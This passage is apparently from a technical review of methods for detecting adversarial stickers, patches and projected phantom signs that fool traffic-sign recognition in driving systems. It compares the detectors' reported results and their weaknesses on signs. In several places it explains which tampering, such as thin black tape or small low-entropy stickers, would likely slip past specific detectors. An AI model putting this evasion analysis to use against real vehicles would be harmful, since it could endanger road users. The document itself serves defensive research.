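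*A Unified Anomaly Detection Methodology for Lane-Following of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the real problem. The researchers noted that earlier one-class detectors had been tried only on stop signs, and they added speed limit 20, keep right and traffic signal signs. They used 20 Boundary Attack images and made 1,200 more with the method behind the 2017 stop sign stickers. Their detectors train only on normal images, to output a high probability of "normal". A network could do that by calling everything normal, so a second term in the training objective forces the output to change when the image does. Against both attacks, the detectors had a larger area under the curve than Deep SVDD and another one-class method. But these stickers, too, were added digitally to existing photographs.

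### Whether clean signs look alike

All these methods assume that clean signs closely resemble one another, that tampering makes a sign look different, and that a network trained on clean signs cannot reproduce the difference. A detector fails if any of these assumptions is wrong.

Clean signs vary a great deal, as shown by the odd angles and bad crops in the OC-NN test and by Ersü's rusty sign. GTSRB contains only daytime video, so a detector trained on it may also classify a clean sign lit by headlights as abnormal.

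Darkness can also hide tampering. Halving every pixel value in the image and its copy cuts the squared error to a quarter. The 4% sticker in the worked example would then score 0.0042 instead of 0.0168, below every threshold in the table. Chalapathy and colleagues evened out the contrast of each image first, which reduces this problem but also amplifies camera noise in dark images.

Blur probably causes more misses than false alarms. Ersü observed that the copies were blurrier than the originals, so a blurred sign should be easy to copy. Blur also softens the edges of a sticker.

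The network has few training images of rare sign types. Han and colleagues had 2,070 training images of keep right but only 210 of speed limit 20, and those 210 show about seven physical signs. Thresholds for rare types are also based on little data. Ersü based the keep left threshold on 90 images of about three signs, which is too few to show how much clean signs vary in age, lighting and surroundings.

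### Whether tampering changes enough

Tampering may change a sign less than clean signs ordinarily differ from each other. The score averages over the whole crop, but a classifier may depend on a few pixels. McAfee's strip of tape covered well under 1% of the 35 mph sign. With the numbers from the worked example, a change to 1% of the sign scores about 0.006, less than half the score of the clean sign in glare.

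A genuine 80 mounted over a 30 would also score low, because the network would copy it as well as any other clean sign.

### Whether the network fails to copy a sticker

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that an autoencoder trained on clean signs will copy stickers badly. Training rewards good copies of clean signs but doesn't penalize good copies of anything else. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, argue that an autoencoder trained only on clean images takes a shortcut by learning to copy any input. Park and colleagues likewise describe ordinary autoencoders as copying familiar and unfamiliar images about equally well. If the network copies the sticker along with the sign, subtracting the copy from the original leaves almost nothing. A tighter bottleneck makes stickers harder to copy, but it also worsens the copies of clean signs,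 so the detection threshold has to rise.

Contaminated training data makes the problem worse. Beggel and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, with zeros as the normal class and 5% twos mixed in. Early in training, it copied zeros much better than twos. By the time it had learned to copy zeros accurately, after more than 4,000 passes through the data, it copied both equally well. They suggest that once the errors on zeros are small, the twos produce the largest errors and so cause most of the remaining adjustments.

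Cleaner data did not solve the problem. Beggel and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images passed) of 0.69 with 1% contamination and 0.68 with 0.1%. The scores were the same for digits that had never appeared in training, which suggests that the network had learned to copy digits in general. A version that controls how the encoder arranges its codes and repeatedly drops images with unusual codes from training reached 0.94 and 0.91 on the digit that contaminated the training data.

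The same thing could easily happen with signs. Some signs in GTSRB have graffiti, and the 780 training images of stop signs show only about 26 physical signs. If one of those signs had a sticker, nearly 4% of the stop sign training images would be contaminated, close to the share in the digit experiment.

### Copying small blocks instead of the whole image

NutNet, built by Lin and colleagues, addresses both the averaging and the copying. It processes the full camera frame before object detection, dividing a frame of 416 by 416 pixels into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 and passing each block through a very small autoencoder. An adversarial patch that covers a tiny part of the frame can fill most of a block, so clean surroundings no longer dilute its reconstruction error.

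To stop the autoencoder from copying everything, Lin and colleagues use what they call destructive training. They paste random noise, stretched and scaled into different patterns, onto some of the clean blocks. The network must copy untouched blocks accurately but turn the altered ones into meaningless noise. It therefore learns not to copy unfamiliar patterns, without needing examples of real patches.

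NutNet then marks every block whose average error exceeds one threshold and, within those blocks, removes only the pixels whose own error exceeds a second threshold. The block test prevents NutNet from deleting stray pixels all over a clean image, and the pixel test fits the removed area to the shape of the patch. The detector then processes the remaining pixels. The whole procedure adds about 8% to the detector's running time.

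Block size involves the same trade-off as the threshold. Small blocks catch smaller patches but cause more false alarms, because a fragment of a clean scene has little context. Lin and colleagues chose 13 pixels because the patches in earlier attacks had to be at least about a thirtieth of the image height to work. Those patches hid people or made a stop sign appear where there was none. Stickers on a real sign can be much smaller. If a 24-inch-wide speed limit sign spans 40 pixels of the frame, McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would be about three pixels long and fill only a small part of a block. Plain black tape also doesn't look much like the noise used in training.

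*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ranks NutNet first among the defences it compares for limiting the effect of patches, but only average for locating them. Later systems also look for the patch itself rather than scoring the whole image. *OD-SHIELD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) again uses an autoencoder to find and remove anomalous regions. *AntiStyler* (2026) masks pixels that have a "random" style, which it associates with adversarial patterns. A football sticker or a strip of tape may not have that style.

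## Finding regions with unusual texture or influence

Other detectors also search an image region by region, as NutNet does, but without making a copy. Some look for unusual texture, since a computed pattern often resembles coloured noise. Others look for regions with unusual influence on the network's output, since a patch has to change that output from a small part of the image. Neither approach needs a model of a clean sign. Researchers have tested both mainly on photographs of people and everyday objects.

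### Sharp edges and unpredictable pixels

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, started from the observation that patches pack many sharp changes of brightness into one place. Their method, LGS, measures the change at each pixel in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b:

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

This gradient magnitude is near zero on a plain surface and high at an edge. LGS rescales it so that the smallest value in the image becomes 0 and the largest 1. It then averages the values over overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and treats any block with an average above 0.1 as suspect. A single sharp edge stays below this threshold. For example, if a vertical edge gives the maximum value to one of a block's 15 columns and the rest are plain, the average is 1/15, or about 0.067. Noise has edges almost everywhere, so its average is much higher.

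LGS then darkens the pixels in suspect blocks, most strongly where the gradient is highest. On ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, noise patches covering about 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell to about 71%, so LGS also removes some detail that the classifier needs. The method needs no training, but users must set a block size, a threshold and a smoothing strength.

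Edges are one sign of noise. Another is that nobody can predict a pixel from the others around it. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, measure this with Shannon entropy, computed in a window that slides across the image:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have brightness value i, and H is in bits. These invented windows have 16 pixels each:

| Window | Brightness values | Entropy |
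|---|---|---|
| Plain red area | All 16 the same | 0 bits |
| Red area with slight camera noise | 12 of one value, 4 of another | 0.81 bits |
| Edge of a white letter on red | 8 of one value, 8 of another | 1 bit |
| Noisy sticker | 8 values, 2 pixels of each | 3 bits |

For the sticker, each pᵢ is 1/8 and log₂(1/8) is −3, so the eight terms add up to 3. Entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. A fine red and white checkerboard would have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the edge of the letter, though LGS would detect an edge at nearly every pixel.

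Tarchoun and colleagues compared windows of 50 by 50 pixels from natural photographs and from adversarial patches. The patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher or so. When the researchers computed a new patch, starting from a plain square, its entropy soon passed the natural average and approached that of random noise. The two ranges still overlapped slightly, because natural scenes vary from clear sky to dense forest. Jedi therefore adjusts its threshold to each image:

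threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from clean images. The designer sets w₁ according to how much risk is acceptable, and w₂ depends on the entropy of the image under test.

Windows above the threshold rarely match the outline of a patch, because some parts of the patch fall below it and edges elsewhere in the scene exceed it. Jedi discards small scattered clusters, on the assumption that they are edges, and passes the rest to an autoencoder that completes partial outlines. Tarchoun and colleagues trained the autoencoder on masks showing likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches.

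A patch counted as detected only if the overlap between its predicted and true outlines exceeded half of their combined area. Jedi detected 87% to 93% of patches in three tests. In a fourth, which used naturalistic patches on outdoor photographs of people, it detected only 38.8%, compared with 73.1% for LGS.

### Regions unlike the rest of the picture

LGS and Jedi identify suspicious regions by a property chosen in advance. In *Anomaly Unveiled*, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) instead look for regions that resemble few others in the same image. They slide a 40-by-40-pixel window across the image in steps of 8 pixels and turn each window into a list of pixel values. Two windows of blue sky give similar lists, which can be plotted as nearby points.

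A clustering method called DBSCAN then groups the points. It counts each point's neighbours within a set distance, builds clusters from points with enough neighbours, and labels points outside every cluster as noise. The defence treats the noise points as the patch and fills the corresponding windows with their average colour.

The researchers supported the claim that patches are outliers by measuring each window's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the image's average window, adjusted for how much the windows normally vary. The distribution of distances had two separate peaks, and the windows on the patch formed the one at larger distances. With 50-by-50-pixel patches, a standard classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 4.5% without the defence and 67.4% with it, compared with 78.4% on clean images.

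The method has no network to train, but the researchers tuned its settings based on how well the classifier performed afterwards. They set the minimum number of points in a neighbourhood to 1,201, but an image at the classifier's usual 224 by 224 pixels yields only 576 windows. Either they used larger images or the figure is a misprint.

*PAD* (2024) locates patches by their semantic independence, meaning that a patch has little to do with the scene around it, and their spatial heterogeneity, meaning that a patch's pixels differ in character from those nearby. It makes a heat map of each property and merges the two.

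The merged map is blurry, so PAD also runs the Segment Anything Model, a large network that can outline the regions in almost any picture. PAD blacks out each outlined region if a large enough share of its area lies within the hot part of the map. If the required share were half, for example, PAD would black out all of a 100-pixel region with 60 hot pixels. PAD needs no attacked images for training, so it is not tied to the kinds of attack in a training set.

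### Learning what patches look like

A network can also learn from examples what patches look like. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) describe SAC, which uses a segmentation network to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. For each of two image collections, they generated 55,000 attacked images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels and trained the network to mark the patches. They then computed new patches to fool the segmentation network and trained it on those as well.

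The network's first outline may have holes, so SAC completes the shape, assuming the patch is square. It checks every possible square of several preset sizes and covers any that differs from the first outline by no more than a chosen share of the square's area. Suppose a patch has 10,000 pixels and the network marks 8,500 of them and nothing else. The outline and the patch differ by 15%, so if the chosen share is at least 15%, SAC is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. The guarantee doesn't hold if the outline is worse or the patch isn't square. For patches of unknown shape, SAC covers both the completed squares and the pixels the network marked.

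When Liu and colleagues added patches to everyday scenes, an undefended detector's mean average precision fell from 49.0% to 14.4%. With SAC, it was 45.0%, and SAC did not reduce performance on clean images. They also tested SAC on photographs of printed patches, for which they trained the network on hand-drawn outlines. SAC cut the rate of successful targeted attacks in these photographs from 7.97% to 2.17%. Because few of these attacks succeeded even without SAC, it is hard to judge how well SAC would handle a printed patch that usually works.

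NAPGuard, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), retrains a YOLOv5 object detector to draw boxes only around patches. Training steers the detector towards the fine, high-frequency detail that makes a patch effective, which the designers call "aggressive" features. During use, a filter removes "natural" features below a set frequency, so that a pleasant picture does not disguise the attack. Such a detector needs many labelled examples. The NAPGuard team's collection, GAP, has 25 types of patch in 9,266 images, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which also compares scores for eleven defences.

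A detector that learns from examples may fail when the next attack looks different. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) retrained SAC on patches from two attack methods. Its F1 score was 0.828 against those attacks but 0.037 against others, nearly all of which it missed.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the same effect with ten patch designs. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features of standard image networks to tell clean images from patched ones. When training and testing used the same design, the best combination of network and classifier was about 99% accurate. When they trained on one design and tested on the other nine, the best average was 79.9% on one image collection and 76.9% on another. Training on a single design is a severe test, but attackers can create designs that a detector has never seen. They warn that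 near-perfect results on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security".

### Moving the suspect region to other pictures

Influence-based detectors measure how a region affects the output. In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) reasoned that a patch made to work in any scene should also control the output in scenes the defender chooses.

SentiNet computes a saliency map using Grad-CAM, which estimates from the network's internal gradients how strongly each area supports the chosen label. It keeps the areas with at least 15% of the map's peak value. These may include real objects as well as the patch, so SentiNet runs the network on separate pieces of the image to find other plausible labels. It then computes maps for those labels, subtracts them and treats what remains as the suspect region.

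SentiNet pastes this region onto 100 clean images and counts how many then receive the suspect label. But a large region can change a label just by covering the object. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents and records the network's average confidence. If confidence stays high, the region is not covering anything important. An attack typically scores high on both measures, because its contents change many labels while noise of the same shape barely lowers confidence. SentiNet draws a curve around the pairs of scores from clean images and flags any image that falls too far outside it. This method does not require examples of attacks.

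Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on photographs with the toaster patch added digitally over about a quarter of each image. SentiNet caught 98.5% of successful attacks and flagged 4.8% of clean images. They also filmed a banana with and without a printed toaster patch. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the 541 frames with the patch and 9.8% of the 610 without it.

Chou and colleagues ran one test of SentiNet on road signs, using 145 cropped photographs of American stop signs. The network had a backdoor, a weakness deliberately planted during training, which made it report a warning sign when a picture of a yellow flower appeared below the word "STOP". Adding the flower digitally fooled the network on 134 signs. SentiNet caught 114 of those (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs (13.1%). These were its worst results. The researchers attribute them to the network's saliency maps, which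 had a grid of only 12 by 12 cells and so included areas unrelated to the label. Because an attacker had already corrupted this network, the test is weaker evidence of how well SentiNet detects stickers that exploit an ordinary one.

SentiNet was also slow. Chou and colleagues estimated that it would take about 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time, even after allowing for faster software. A car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres in that time. *Jujutsu* (2021) later used a similar idea, moving the salient region to another image and checking whether that image then gets the same label.

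Simply covering the most influential region does not work, because clean images have one too. Naseer and colleagues tested an earlier defence, digital watermarking, which finds this region with a saliency map and processes it before classification. Its accuracy was 67.7% on images with small noise patches but 52.8% on clean ones. The map highlighted the patch near the border of attacked images, but in clean images it highlighted the object that the network was supposed to recognise.

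### Counting clusters at many thresholds

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) examine the network's first layer rather than its final label, and treat strong activity there as a sign of importance. An earlier detector, Themis, similarly marked first-layer cells whose activity exceeded a fixed threshold, looked for dense groups of them, and raised an alarm if covering one group changed the output. The right threshold depends on the images, the network and the attack, and an attacker who learns it can try to keep activity just below it. *Saliuitl* (2025) raises the same objection to fixed thresholds on entropy and on semantic consistency.

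SpaNN avoids choosing one level by using many. It begins by adding up the outputs of the first layer's filters at each position, which gives a single map of activity, M. It then makes 20 black and white versions of that map, with thresholds β of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. A cell is white if

M(i, j) ≥ β · max(M)

For instance, if the most active cell has a value of 10, every cell with a value of at least 3 is white at β = 0.3.

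SpaNN next uses DBSCAN to group the white cells in each version, linking only cells that are directly next to each other and requiring at least four together. It then computes four numbers for each version: the number of clusters, the average distance between cells within a cluster, the variation in that average across clusters, and the number of white cells.

As the threshold rises, white cells disappear from every image, but they disappear in a different pattern when a patch is present, because a patch creates a dense area of strong activity while activity in a clean photograph is more even. SpaNN computes the four numbers at each of the 20 thresholds, which gives four curves, and rescales each curve to run between −1 and 1. A small neural network takes the curves as input and returns a score from 0 for clean to 1 for attacked. Because the score depends on the shape of the curves, an attacker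 cannot escape detection by keeping activity below one particular level.

The small network needs attacked images for training. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it only on images with a single patch, then tested SpaNN on images with up to four. For photographs of people, they tested with a naturalistic patch that was not used in training. The table shows the share of clean and attacked images that SpaNN classified correctly, counting only attacks that changed the recogniser's output.

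| Test images | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, people outdoors | 90.2% | 95.1% | not tested |
| Pascal VOC, general photographs | 86.1% | 91.2% | not tested |
| ImageNet, general photographs | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small general photographs | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Themis did slightly better on ImageNet with one patch, at 97.7%, but fell to 63.9% with two, probably because it covers one suspect area at a time, so the other patch keeps the label wrong. This matters for signs because the 2017 attack and McAfee's first attack both used several separate stickers.

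The table does not show how often SpaNN would flag a clean image. SpaNN also detects patches that fail to change the output, with 92.1% accuracy for a single patch on the photographs of people. Byrd Victorica and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives early warning. In a car, this could cause alarms about harmless stickers.

### Planting a canary

Feng and colleagues detect patches by using software to add a small picture, such as a zebra, to the camera image. They adjust the picture until the object detector finds the zebra in clean images but misses it when a patch is nearby. If the detector misses the zebra, the system raises an alarm. The picture serves the same purpose as the canaries miners once carried, which succumbed to gas before people did.

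The canary has to be close to the patch, whose position is unknown. Feng and colleagues found that a hiding attack usually leaves a weak response to the object, with a score too low for the detector to report. YOLOv2, for example, ignores boxes that score below 0.5, so the defence looks for ignored boxes that score above 0.05. It puts the canary at the centre of such a box or 30 pixels to one side, then runs the detector again. If there are no such boxes, the system treats the image as clean and stops. Unlike a check on cropped signs, the canary can therefore catch hiding attacks.

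To make the canary, the researchers minimise

L = 2·L(clean) − L(attacked)

Each term measures how badly the detector does at finding the zebra, in either clean or attacked images. Minimising L therefore makes the zebra easy to find in clean images and hard to find in attacked ones. The factor of 2 keeps the canary from becoming so fragile that the detector misses it in clean images too. Training used between 16 and 120 attacked images, depending on the detector, all from one attack method.

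A companion picture, the "woodpecker", counteracts the patch, and the system raises an alarm if the detector then reports an object it had not reported before.

In tests with 8,760 attacked images, of which 1,960 were photographs of printed patches, the canary alone had an F1 score of 0.948. On attack methods absent from its training, it scored 0.926, while the retrained SAC scored 0.037. The canary wrongly flagged 4.9% of clean images and the woodpecker 1.4%. Using both raised F1 to 0.964 and the false positive rate to 5.5%. Detection took about a tenth of a second per image, which is too slow to check every frame at 25 frames per second.

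### How the methods fare on signs

Signs hardly feature in the published tests of these detectors.

| Detector | Subjects of the test photographs |
|---|---|
| LGS | General objects |
| Jedi | General objects, people |
| Anomaly Unveiled | General objects |
| SAC | Everyday scenes, overhead views, printed patches |
| SentiNet | Faces, general objects, a banana, cropped stop signs |
| SpaNN | People, general objects |
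| Canary | People, cars, bicycles, dogs, trains |

SAC's everyday scenes come from COCO, which includes stop signs among its 80 object types, but Liu and colleagues report only an average over all types. SentiNet's test on 145 stop signs is therefore the only direct evidence, and it used a network with a backdoor. The other methods' performance on signs has to be inferred from how they work.

Signs have high contrast by design, which is a problem for LGS. A black stroke on a white speed limit sign has two sharp edges. If the stroke crosses a block from top to bottom, two of the block's 15 columns reach the maximum gradient, and the block's average gradient is 0.133. That exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so LGS would darken the edges of a genuine digit. On a crop of 32 by 32 pixels, each block covers more than a fifth of the image, so few blocks would avoid both the border and the digits.

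Entropy-based detection is less likely to flag lettering, since a clean edge between two colours scores only about 1 bit. But Jedi relies on natural areas of high entropy being scattered, so that it can discard them. On a small sign, the letters and border are so close together that the blur and camera noise around them could form one solid cluster. McAfee's black tape would easily escape detection, because its surface scores close to 0 bits and its edge about 1, like the digit it extends.

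Anomaly Unveiled compares windows within the picture, but a crop of 48 by 48 pixels holds only four of them, too few to form meaningful clusters. A full frame holds plenty, but the whole sign may then be the outlier. PAD might black out a genuine sign, because a flat printed panel in bright colours, often surrounded by leaves or sky, is close to its description of a patch.

Every measure of texture becomes less effective as the sign gets farther away. Suppose an attacker prints a random pattern of one-centimetre squares on a sign 60 centimetres wide, and the sign spans 15 pixels in the image. Each pixel then averages 16 squares, so the random differences between pixels are a quarter of those between squares. An attack meant to work at that range needs coarser shapes, which have fewer edges and lower entropy.

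The number of pixels also limits the entropy a region can have. A sticker covering a tenth of one of the smallest signs in GTSRB occupies about 20 pixels, and their entropy cannot exceed log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, even if they all differ. Tarchoun and colleagues tried fixed thresholds from 5 to about 6.1 bits on larger images. A smaller window would need a lower threshold, which would make stickers harder to distinguish from lettering. The patches in SpaNN's ImageNet tests measured 32 by 32 pixels, about fifty times the area of the 20-pixel sticker.

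Testing for influence can cause false alarms on clean signs, because a sign's central symbol should decide the label. On a clean 30 km/h sign, the salient region is the number. If SentiNet pasted it over the numbers on other speed limit signs, the network would label them all 30, just as if the region were a successful patch. The noise test should prevent this false alarm. Noise over those numbers would lower the network's confidence, which marks the region as one that covers something important.

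However, a sticker over the 3 would produce the same two results, because it changes the label and noise of the same size would also hide a digit. SentiNet would probably pass the sticker as clean. With McAfee's tape, the salient region would probably be the entire altered digit, which the network already reads as an 8.

Detectors that measure influence are less likely than texture detectors to flag harmless stickers. A football sticker in the corner of a stop sign may have fine print and sharp edges, which a texture detector is likely to flag. If SentiNet pasted that sticker onto other signs, their labels would probably stay the same, so SentiNet would raise no alarm. That is the right result for a vehicle that only needs to know whether it can trust the reading.

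The canary would need redesigning for signs. Feng and colleagues make each canary for one type of object, so a designer would have to treat all signs as one type or make dozens of canaries. Their canary for YOLOv2 is also too large for small signs, since it is 60 pixels wide and would cover a sign 20 pixels wide.

A texture-based detector could learn how much edge and entropy each part of each type of sign normally has, and flag only the excess. On a stop sign, it would ignore the four letters but flag a patch of detail below them. Like Ersü's separate networks, though, it would depend on the recogniser identifying the type of sign correctly.

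## Checking a sign against time, place and other sensors

The tape that turned a 35 into an 85 left a sign with ordinary colours and lettering, and a genuine 80 sign mounted over a 30 leaves nothing abnormal in the image. A vehicle can still detect both changes if the reading conflicts with other information, such as an earlier frame, the sign's shape, its surroundings or a map.

A second source helps only if it tends to fail on different signs from the first, and an attacker will look for causes that make both fail. Suppose the recogniser and a check each err on 1% of signs. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.01% of signs. If half of each one's errors come from a shared cause, such as glare or a sticker that affects both, they err together on about 0.5% of signs, fifty times as often.

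### Successive frames

A car sees the same sign in many frames, and an attack may not work in all of them. The graffiti-style stickers of 2017 failed only at close range, so a car's reading of the sign could change at the end of its approach. Such a change is evidence of tampering, but it comes too late for the car to brake gently.

Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, tested every frame separately and then took a majority vote. Their detector, VisionGuard*, changes the brightness of the image and runs the classifier again. The probabilities should barely move for a clean sign, but the effect of a sticker is more fragile. To measure the movement, the detector computes

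D(g, g′) = Σ g_c ln(g_c / g′_c)

where g_c is the probability of class c before the change and g′_c the probability after it. It computes D in both directions, keeps the smaller value and flags the frame if that exceeds a threshold, which was 0.43 for LISA-CNN, the small American sign classifier from the 2017 experiments. For example, suppose the classifier gives "speed limit" 0.9 and "stop" 0.1, and after brightening gives 0.3 and 0.7. The two values are 0.79 and 1.03, so the detector flags the frame. If at least half the frames in a recent window have flags, it treats the sign as attacked.

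Kaur and colleagues filmed clean and stickered signs with a smartphone at 30 frames per second, starting about 15 metres away. The table shows the share of frames that the detector classified correctly with LISA-CNN.

| Sign | Current frame only | Last 10 frames | Last 30 frames | All frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 87.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed limit 35 | 85.4% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
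| Clean yield | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Attacked speed limit 35 | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Attacked yield | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Voting usually helped, but the detector still raised false alarms on 7% of the clean stop sign frames when it used the whole video. Kaur and colleagues prove that a vote over L frames beats a single frame if the single-frame detector is right with probability p above one half, its errors are independent, and

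L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

At p = 0.9 this requires 10 frames, and at p = 0.6 it requires 81.

The measured results do not fit the assumption that errors in different frames are independent. If they were independent, a detector that was right on 87.4% of clean stop sign frames would be right more than 99% of the time when it took a vote over ten frames, but the vote was right 88.6% of the time. Neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same light, so an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next.

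Voting can also make results worse when a detector is wrong in most frames. Kaur and colleagues applied the same voting scheme to an older entropy-based detector, which recognised attacked 35 signs in only 34% of single frames. When it voted across all frames, its score fell to 11.2%.

A check that relies on the reading changing between frames cannot detect an attack that works from every distance. LISA-CNN misread the 2017 poster in every sampled frame, and its successive readings agreed. The brightness test does not need the reading to change between frames, but a pattern that still causes a misreading when one frame is brightened may well do so in every frame.

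### Shape, colour and text

An octagonal sign cannot be a speed limit sign, even if the classifier labels it as one. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) builds such rules into a system called KEMLP. Smaller auxiliary models detect a sign's shape, colour and contents alongside the main classifier. The system combines their outputs using "permissive" rules, where a feature is enough to establish a label, and "preventative" rules, where a label requires a feature.

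Each possible answer collects the weights of the rules it satisfies, plus the weight of the main classifier if the two agree. Its probability is proportional to the exponential of the total. KEMLP learns the weights from data, but these are invented, for a stop sign whose stickers have fooled the main classifier:

| Evidence | Weight | Added to "stop sign" | Added to "not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
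| Main classifier reports another sign | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Text model finds "STOP", which implies a stop sign | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shape model finds an octagon, which a stop sign requires | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 4 |

The probability of a stop sign is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or 73%, so KEMLP overrides the classifier. If the stickers also hid the octagonal outline, "stop sign" would lose 2 points and its probability would fall to 27%.

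A classifier trained on German and American signs correctly identified physically altered stop signs 5% of the time on its own and 87.5% of the time within KEMLP. It classified every clean image correctly with or without KEMLP. The accuracies are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used about 40 images of each kind. The stickers were designed to fool only the main classifier, so the auxiliary models were not tested against an attack aimed at them.

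KEMLP helped less when an attack disturbed the whole image. It raised accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% against moderate noise computed to fool the main classifier, but only from 3.6% to 26.1% against the strongest noise. Noise of this kind covers the sign's outline, colours and lettering, so it can affect every model at once.

Gürel and colleagues also derive a guarantee for a simplified case in which the main classifier is right on every clean sign and wrong on every attacked one. With n rules of each type, accuracy is at least

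1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is the rate at which an auxiliary model gives its signal correctly and ε the rate at which it gives it wrongly. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 51% for one rule of each type and 97% for five. The proof assumes that the models err independently once the true label is fixed and the image is known to be clean or attacked. Five models that all depend on the same visible outline would not meet that condition.

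Rules about shape and colour also can't distinguish signs of the same family. A 35 and an 85 are both white rectangles with black digits. A text model might help if it still read the taped digit as a 3, but it might just as easily make the same mistake as the classifier.

### Whether the sign is a real object

A picture of a stop sign has the same shape, colour and text as a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed a stop sign for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They call such images phantoms. For traffic signs, this is called an appearing attack.

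Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one aspect of a detected sign, and a fifth combines their internal outputs into a verdict. Consider a stop sign projected onto a brick wall at night:

| Network | Input | What gives the projection away |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign blanked out | Signs do not normally appear in the middle of a wall |
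| Surface | The cropped sign in colour | Bricks and mortar show through the red |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | The image is brighter than a sign lit by headlights |
| Depth | The apparent movement of each point between frames | The sign moves with the wall, while a sign on a post shifts against its background |

The researchers collected real signs by driving through city streets at night, and phantoms by driving past projections on nine surfaces. At a threshold that flagged no real signs, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. GhostBusters took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. The test images were a fifth of the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would work on new surfaces or on billboards in daylight.

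Separating the four aspects reduces the risk that one network learns a single obvious clue, such as brightness, and ignores the rest. On 90% of the samples, at least one of the four networks differed from the others. But they all use the same camera, so a dirty lens or heavy rain could affect them together.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes stop signs and other signs hidden in printed advertisements, which fool commercial driver-assistance systems because the systems ignore a sign's colour and surroundings. A poster gives off no light of its own, so a detector can't use emitted light as a clue and would have to rely mainly on context and surface.

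GhostBusters would also miss most tampering. A stop sign with stickers is still a real metal plate on a post at a junction, so all four networks should accept it.

### Vision-language models as judges of plausibility

A vision-language model could in principle apply much broader knowledge, such as the fact that an 85 mph limit makes no sense outside a school. Published tests have mainly used ordinary signs and signals in the wrong place. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a real case in which an autonomous vehicle halted in flowing traffic because the rear of a truck had graphics resembling stop signs.

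Early results were poor. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated street scenes, some with a stop sign on a billboard. It flagged 12% of the frames with such a sign and 3% of the normal ones. Their own method, which compares each object's visual features with those in a store of normal scenes, flagged 17% and 11% respectively. They suggest that GPT-4o had too few examples in its prompt and that the simulated images may have hindered it.

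Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, had models describe the street, the infrastructure, the moving objects, and the weather and lighting separately before judging whether they fitted together. They used this procedure, with human corrections, to label real driving photographs, then trained a smaller model to give a verdict in one step. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous scenes, the smaller model caught 90.8% of the anomalous scenes with an overall accuracy of 93.8%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. These figures cover all types of anomaly, however, and only about 40% of the anomalous images in the collection involved signs, signals or other infrastructure.

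*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a car's response suits the scene. The system gives a vision-language model a short video clip that ends before the car reacts, and the model predicts whether a driver should continue, slow, stop or wait. The system then compares the prediction with the car's actual motion. In one example, the model recognised a "STOP" symbol as part of an overhead billboard and predicted that the car should continue. The car had braked from about 45 mph to a standstill, so the system reported an anomaly.

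On 235 computer-generated clips, this method was 83.0% accurate, compared with 74.5% for the same model judging the video in a single step. It caught 85 of 110 inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 15 of 125 appropriate ones. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Adejumo and colleagues chose part of the model's instructions from more than 30 wordings by comparing results on these same clips, which probably inflates the scores.

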